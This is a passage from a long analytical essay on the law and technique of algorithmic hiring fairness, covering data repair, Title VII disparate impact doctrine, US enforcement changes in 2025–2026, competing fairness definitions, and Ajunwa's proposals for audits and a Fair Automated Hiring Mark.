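The most helpful precedent is *Bauer v. Lynch*, which a federal appeals court decided in January 2016, two months before Ajunwa and her co-authors posted their essay. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees to do 14. A man who had managed 29 sued under Title VII, also citing the ban on different cutoffs. The court held that an employer may set different fitness standards for men and women that are equally hard for each sex to meet. This is close to the idea that equal ranks within a group deserve equal treatment. However, the court relied on physical differences between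 men and women, so its reasoning doesn't support adjusting scores by race.

### Defences of race-aware algorithms

Legal scholars have defended race-aware algorithms in two ways. In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, Bent (2020) considered a program for promoting fire captains that weighs the same variables differently for white and nonwhite candidates. Bent looked to the Supreme Court's affirmative action decisions, which have let employers adopt some voluntary, race-conscious plans under limited conditions.

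Kim thinks this concedes too much, because it assumes that taking race into account discriminates against white people and therefore needs special justification. Employers already collect racial data and recruit more widely to diversify their applicants, and courts have not treated these practices as discrimination. Designers also make many choices in building a model, and several models may predict equally well but disagree about individuals. If no single model is correct, an applicant cannot claim a right to a particular model's result. Kim concludes that designers may lawfully use race to find gaps in their data or to reconsider what the model should predict.

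This defence covers the essay's detection test much better than its repair of the data. The test uses race or sex to examine the data as a whole and changes nobody's score. Repair uses an applicant's group when making a prediction. Kim places this in a legal grey area, though she argues that some such uses are not disparate treatment. She also thinks some strategies for removing bias are probably unlawful. According to Raghavan and Kim, few developers use group data in hiring predictions because they worry about doing so.

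An employer could therefore use the detection test without the repair. If the test found a proxy, the employer could drop or replace that item for every applicant, or choose the model with the least disparate impact from several equally accurate ones. Vendors already do something similar. They compare selection rates, remove the data that contribute most to a gap, rebuild the model, and repeat until it passes. This method is cruder than repair and may discard useful information, but it gives every applicant with the same data the same score.

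Even this may not satisfy the Office of Legal Counsel, which considers a race-neutral step intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That view is hard to reconcile with Justice Kennedy's remark about designing tests. Bent's approach has also become harder to use, because the EEOC rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action on 29 June 2026. Employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith, as the law firm Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) explains.

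### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order tells every agency to give such enforcement low priority and tells the administration to review pending cases, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025).

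That September, the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of the month. Workers would receive letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own, Bloomberg Law reported in *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). One worker sued the agency in October for closing her charge. The agency has also cut many of the in-house statisticians and labour economists who would build a case about hiring software, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

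The EEOC's *National Enforcement Plan* (2026), which chair Andrea Lucas signed on 4 June, confirmed the change. It prioritizes intentional discrimination and includes race- and sex-based quotas among its targets, as Colosimo explains in *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*. An employer that adjusted applicants' data by race might now attract the agency's attention for doing so. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democratic president, objected to the plan and pointed to the growing use of biased AI tools in employment, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

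The four-fifths guideline is being phased out but appears to have remained in effect into December 2026. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November rescinding its interpretation of the Uniform Guidelines, effective January 2027, but no such rule seems to have appeared by early December. Other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines, though the federal personnel office removed references to them from its own hiring rules on 31 July, as NT Lakis reported in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*.

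In a separate proposal, the EEOC plans to stop requiring employers to keep records that would allow analysis of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. This may matter more for data repair, because without such records an auditor could run neither the detection test nor the repair. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) advises employers to keep the records anyway, because private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate impact claims. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not have the force of law.

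The best-known private suit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, reasoning that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide action under the federal age discrimination law.

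Data repair also faces the fewest legal obstacles when it corrects for age. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its opinion, and Congress left it out of the ban on score adjustment. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, so an employer could probably raise older applicants' scores. But a plaintiff could not use the availability of the repair to make an employer adopt it, because the age law lets an employer rely on any reasonable factor other than age, even if a less discriminatory alternative exists.

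States and cities have added their own requirements. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit and publish the ratio of each group's selection rate to the highest group's rate. The city does not set a minimum ratio. California's rules, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as proxies for protected attributes.

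These laws support the essay's call for testing, but they cannot authorise every repair, because Title VII overrides any state law that requires or permits an employment practice it forbids. A state therefore cannot let employers adjust test scores by race or sex, though it can order them to search their data for proxies.

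## Other definitions of fairness, and Ajunwa's later view

Data repair enforces one idea of fairness, that an employer should select members of each group at the same rate. "Hiring by Algorithm" took this idea from the four-fifths rule. Computer scientists proposed other definitions both before and after 2016, some of which conflict with equal selection rates. Ajunwa later argued that algorithmic bias should not be framed as a technical problem.

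### Earlier work on discrimination in data

Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini helped to start the field with *Discrimination-aware Data Mining* (2008). They searched records of past decisions for patterns that disadvantaged a protected group. Suppose a bank refuses credit to 25% of applicants from one city, but to 75% of the Black applicants from that city. The second rate is three times the first, and a regulator could set the highest ratio it would allow. They also looked for indirect patterns, in which a postcode stands in for race. Their method finds discrimination in decisions already made, whereas the 2015 detection test assesses what a future algorithm could do with the data.

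In *Classifying without Discriminating* (2009), Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders tried to correct the records. They ranked people by a program's estimate of how likely they were to be accepted, then changed the recorded outcomes of borderline cases. If an employer had hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, they would relabel the ten highest-ranked rejected women as hired and the ten lowest-ranked hired men as rejected. The record would then show 40 hires from each group. However, an algorithm trained on this record can still use every proxy, so nothing guarantees equal rates in its own decisions. The 2015 repair changes the attributes and leaves the outcomes alone, so Friedler and her colleagues could offer a guarantee for any algorithm trained on the repaired data.

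### Treating similar people alike

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues objected in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) that equal selection rates can hide unfairness to individuals. An employer could interview the same share of each group but deliberately pick weak candidates from one group, then cite their poor performance as a reason not to hire from that group.

Dwork and colleagues instead required an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. They assumed a measure d(x, y) of how much two people differ for the task at hand. The algorithm M gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D measures how far apart two people's probabilities are. The rule is

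D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two applicants differ by 0.1 on d, for example, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points. This limit depends on d, and Dwork and colleagues did not say how to find d for a given job. They suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it.

Data repair breaks this rule if d compares raw scores, because a man and a woman with the same original score can end up with very different scores after repair. It satisfies the rule if d compares ranks within each group, because people of equal rank receive equal repaired scores. Someone must therefore decide which comparison is right before using the rule to judge whether repair is fair.

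### Equal selection rates or equal opportunity

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed another test in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires the true positive rate, the share of qualified people whom the algorithm selects, to be the same in every group. They objected to requiring equal selection rates partly because that rules out even a perfect predictor when one group has a larger share of qualified members than another.

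Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified according to the employer's records.

| Policy | Men selected | Women selected | Share of qualified men selected | Share of qualified women selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select everyone who is qualified | 60 | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Select equal numbers, best first | 45 | 45 | 75% | 100% |
| Meet both demands | 30 | 30 | 50% | 50% |

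The first policy gives qualified men and women the same chance of selection, but its selection ratio of 0.50 fails the four-fifths rule. The second passes that rule but rejects 15 qualified men and selects 15 unqualified women. The third gives qualified men and women the same chance and passes the rule, but only by selecting 15 unqualified women and rejecting 15 qualified women.

Hardt, Price and Srebro also proposed a stricter test, which also requires unqualified people to have the same chance of selection in every group. Let t be the chance for qualified applicants and f the chance for unqualified ones. Equal selection rates would then require 0.6t + 0.4f = 0.3t + 0.7f, which is true only if t = f, so the employer would have to ignore qualifications.

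The choice of definition can substantially affect a lender's profit. In a case study of American credit scores, Hardt, Price and Srebro estimated that a lender would keep about 93% of its maximum profit if it equalised true positive rates across racial groups, but only about 70% if it equalised acceptance rates.

In hiring, though, their test relies on the employer's record of who is qualified. If supervisors had overlooked half of the qualified women, the true number of qualified women would be 60, the same as for men. The first policy would then select every qualified man but only half of the qualified women. The employer could meet both demands without sacrifice by selecting the 60 qualified people of each sex.

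### What a gap in scores means

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian took up this problem in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, which they posted in September 2016, six months after the essay with Ajunwa. They distinguish the qualities an employer cares about, such as diligence, from the data that stand in for them, such as school grades. Nobody can observe the qualities directly, so anyone who designs a fair procedure has to make an assumption about how the data relate to the qualities.

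They describe two assumptions. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the data measure people accurately. If so, an algorithm can treat similar people alike by relying on the data, and repairing the data would introduce errors. The second, "we're all equal", is that the groups do not differ in the relevant qualities, so any gap in the data comes from biased measurement. In that case, repair removes an error, while an algorithm that treats people with similar data alike will pass the bias on. No one can tell from the data which assumption is correct, because both are about something the data do not record.

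So the three computer scientists' own repair method makes decisions more accurate if supervisors underrated women, but less accurate if the recorded gap is real. The abstract of "Hiring by Algorithm," which calls for the law to mandate repair, doesn't mention that the effect on accuracy depends on whether the gap is real.

The gap in *Griggs*, which the Supreme Court traced to unequal schooling, is harder to classify, because a test might still accurately measure what applicants can do now. One could argue for repair on the ground that applicants should not be harmed twice by that injustice. This would be a moral argument about who should bear the burden, which better measurement could not settle.

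### Two legal responses from the same period

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst were less hopeful about the law than Ajunwa and her co-authors. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), they described several ways data mining can harm a protected group. An employer might define a good worker in a way that favours one group, or train software on biased or unrepresentative records. Attributes relevant to the job might also serve as proxies for membership in the group, and an employer could use any of these problems to disguise deliberate discrimination.

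Repair deals well with proxies, and it prevents an employer from using the repaired attributes as cover for favouring one group. Barocas and Selbst were also concerned that employers may collect attributes that describe a protected group less well. Repair cannot supply the missing information. If the data are little help in predicting which women will do the job well, repair will raise the number of women hired to the men's level, but the software will still choose badly among the women who apply.

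Barocas and Selbst's main legal worry was the business necessity defence, which Ajunwa and her co-authors hoped to defeat with repaired data. An employer could use this defence for a model that predicts job performance well, even if its predictions reflect past prejudice, so Barocas and Selbst doubted that Title VII could address much of the harm.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues presented *Accountable Algorithms*, published in 2017, at the same Yale conference as the essay. They argued that disclosing a program's code would not show why it reached a decision or whether the decision was fair. They proposed cryptographic techniques that would let an organisation prove it had applied the same rule to everyone, without revealing the rule. *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (Ajunwa, 2021) recounts their further suggestion that an employer hire a few randomly chosen applicants whom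 the software ranks low, to test whether its predictions are right. This would provide evidence about rejected applicants, which employers normally lack.

Kroll and colleagues also took *Ricci* as a warning that an organisation might be unable to correct an algorithm after seeing its results. Like Ajunwa and her co-authors, they therefore preferred to deal with discrimination in advance. Pauline Kim replied that the law lets employers audit an algorithm and revise it for future use. Ajunwa later went further, arguing that the spirit of discrimination law requires such audits.

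### "A legal problem, not a technical problem"

Ajunwa and colleagues had posted their essay under SSRN number 2746078. By 15 August 2019, when Ajunwa last revised the record, it contained a different work by Ajunwa alone, "The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention". The record still showed the original posting date of 10 March 2016, with no explanation for the replacement. The new article, published in the *Cardozo Law Review* in 2020, does not mention the joint essay, its other authors or data repair.

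In it, Ajunwa calls it "misguided" to frame algorithmic bias as a technical problem. The central claim is that bias enters hiring largely because American law defers to employers. In every state except Montana, employers can by default dismiss a worker for almost any reason. Ajunwa also cites the law professor Wendy Parker, who studied 659 race discrimination cases and concluded that judges tend to assume such claims have no merit. Employers can therefore choose vague or irrelevant criteria, and software applies those criteria to far more people than a single manager could.

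Ajunwa's main example is "cultural fit", an employer's sense that a candidate suits the organisation. In a 2016 survey, 60% of recruiters gave it the highest importance, compared with 19% for grades. Ajunwa acknowledges a study in which interviewers judged fit fairly accurately, but argues that the idea leaves a lot of room for stereotypes.

The courts' deference to employers is clearest in *Natay v. Murray School District* (2005). The plaintiff was the only Native American among 47 newly hired provisional teachers. The principal described her as "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place", and the district later renewed every contract in the group except hers. She lost because the superintendent had made the final decision, and she could not show that he was biased or had merely approved the principal's wishes. The case involved no software, so it supports Ajunwa's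 claim about deference but not the claim that algorithms make the problem worse.

For that, Ajunwa relies partly on an employment lawyer's story about a client who was considering a résumé screener. An audit found that the two factors the screener treated as most indicative of job performance were being named Jared and having played lacrosse in high school. The client decided not to use the screener.

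This example shows a limit of data repair. Suppose an employer scores applicants by their years of lacrosse. Repair would give men's and women's scores the same distribution, so the employer would hire equal shares of each sex. But it would still choose those who had played the longest within each sex, which is an absurd criterion. Ajunwa wants the law to require that every criterion in algorithmic hiring help judge whether a person can do the job. Under current disparate impact law, an employer has to justify a criterion only after a plaintiff has shown a disparity.

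Ajunwa also criticises scholars of law and technology for concentrating on technical fairness and forgetting that neutral variables can stand in for protected ones. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that deleting the race column is enough, but it does not apply to repair, because the 2015 method was a technical attempt to find and remove those proxies.

### Discrimination per se

Ajunwa also proposes a third way to sue under Title VII, alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact. A plaintiff could argue that a hiring practice was so egregious that it amounted to "discrimination per se". The employer would then have to prove that the practice was not discriminatory. This would help applicants who cannot find evidence of intent or get the data for a statistical case.

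Ajunwa takes negligence per se, a rule in accident law, as her model. In *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), a Minnesota drugstore clerk sold poison without the label that state law required, and the customer took it and died. The court had no serious doubt about liability because the clerk had neglected a legal duty meant to protect customers. Ajunwa reasons that if an employer deliberately fails to audit its hiring software and correct unlawful bias, a court could likewise infer an intent to discriminate.

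The analogy is imperfect because Minnesota had a labelling law, while Title VII has no provision on audits. Ajunwa acknowledges this by making the argument conditional on a future law that requires them. The proposal is also very broad. One example it gives is the use of proxies that could merely have an adverse impact, which might describe most of the data employers use. Ajunwa leaves courts to set the limits case by case, and answers employers' complaints about the burden by arguing that they already have to supervise human recruiters for discrimination.

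Data repair could still be useful under this doctrine. Ajunwa would require employers to "audit and correct" their software but does not say how, so an employer might try to meet the burden by showing that its data had passed the 2015 detection test. Ajunwa would also count neglect as evidence of intent. This inference matters more now that the Office of Legal Counsel wants to tie disparate impact liability to intent, though there is little reason to expect that office to accept it.

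### Audits and the Fair Automated Hiring Mark

In the 2021 article, Ajunwa criticises "techno-solutionist" approaches, including new hiring programs whose makers promise to eliminate bias. She argues that nobody can verify these promises without an established system of audits, and that any "solely" technical solution will fall short without legal oversight. She does not reject technical tools altogether, and her criticism would not apply to the joint essay, which combined a technical method with a legal mandate and inspection by lawyers.

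Much of the essay's certification proposal reappears in the article, which does not cite the essay. Ajunwa proposes a Fair Automated Hiring Mark, again modelled on Ayres and Brown's seal. Teams of lawyers and either software engineers or data scientists would audit employers' hiring algorithms, and an employer that passed could display the mark in its job advertisements. The essay's teams would have certified that an employer had repaired its data, while these auditors would return periodically to check the software for disparate impact. They would therefore be more likely to notice if an employer became more selective and an earlier certificate no longer held.

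Ajunwa wants the law to require both internal and external audits. The article compares internal audits to those that banks conduct, and bases the requirement on a duty of care that several legal scholars believe employers already owe. An audit by itself does not change anyone's score, so it avoids the main legal objection to repair.

It still needs a definition of bias, however, and the auditor or the employer has to choose one. Ajunwa calls the detection of disparate impact "a relatively simple matter" of applying the four-fifths rule, the same standard the essay used. On the dispute between group and individual fairness, the article says that organisations must choose according to the context and the law.

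The computer scientists who worked with Ajunwa on the essay were also working on audits by 2016. Haverford College's *Our Research on Algorithmic Fairness* lists a paper they wrote with four others, *Auditing Black-box Models by Obscuring Features*. The paper uses a form of repair to examine finished software. The auditor removes all trace of one attribute from the test data, runs the software on the altered data, and measures how much its accuracy falls. A large fall means the software relied on that attribute, directly or through proxies.

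Audits also need data on race, sex and age, which many applicants decline to give. Ajunwa would make the questions compulsory. The software would store the answers separately, like the tear-off sheet on an old paper application, and hide them from decision-makers until after the hiring decision. This suits an audit well, but repair needs the same information before the software scores anyone.

Some applicants never enter the data. Ajunwa describes a woman who could work only between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. After she entered those hours, the online application would not let her continue. In another case, a 53-year-old man found that the menu of graduation dates went back only to 2000. If they gave up, the employer might have no record that they had tried to apply.

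Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an application, and 40 of the women get stuck and leave. The software then selects 50 of the men and 30 of the remaining 60 women. The recorded selection rates are both 50%, so the employer appears to treat men and women equally. Among everyone who started, however, the women's rate is 30%, and the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.60. Neither the 2015 detection test nor the repair could reveal this, because both use only the recorded applicants. Ajunwa would require hiring systems to keep data on failed and incomplete applications.

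The article considers a government agency and a private organisation as possible certifiers. Ajunwa worried that a change of administration could undermine a federal agency. She noted that in 2017 the EEOC's acting chair, whom President Trump had appointed, suspended an Obama-era rule on collecting pay data. The EEOC's retreat from disparate impact in 2025 and 2026 has made her concern look well founded.

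Private audits have their own problems. HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, commissioned an outside audit and announced the results in January 2021. The auditors examined only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the custom assessments that HireVue builds for particular employers. Those may be trained on an employer's records of hiring and job performance, and so repeat any bias in them. Ajunwa welcomed the audit as a first step but thought it showed the need for common standards, and perhaps for compulsory audits by a government agency.
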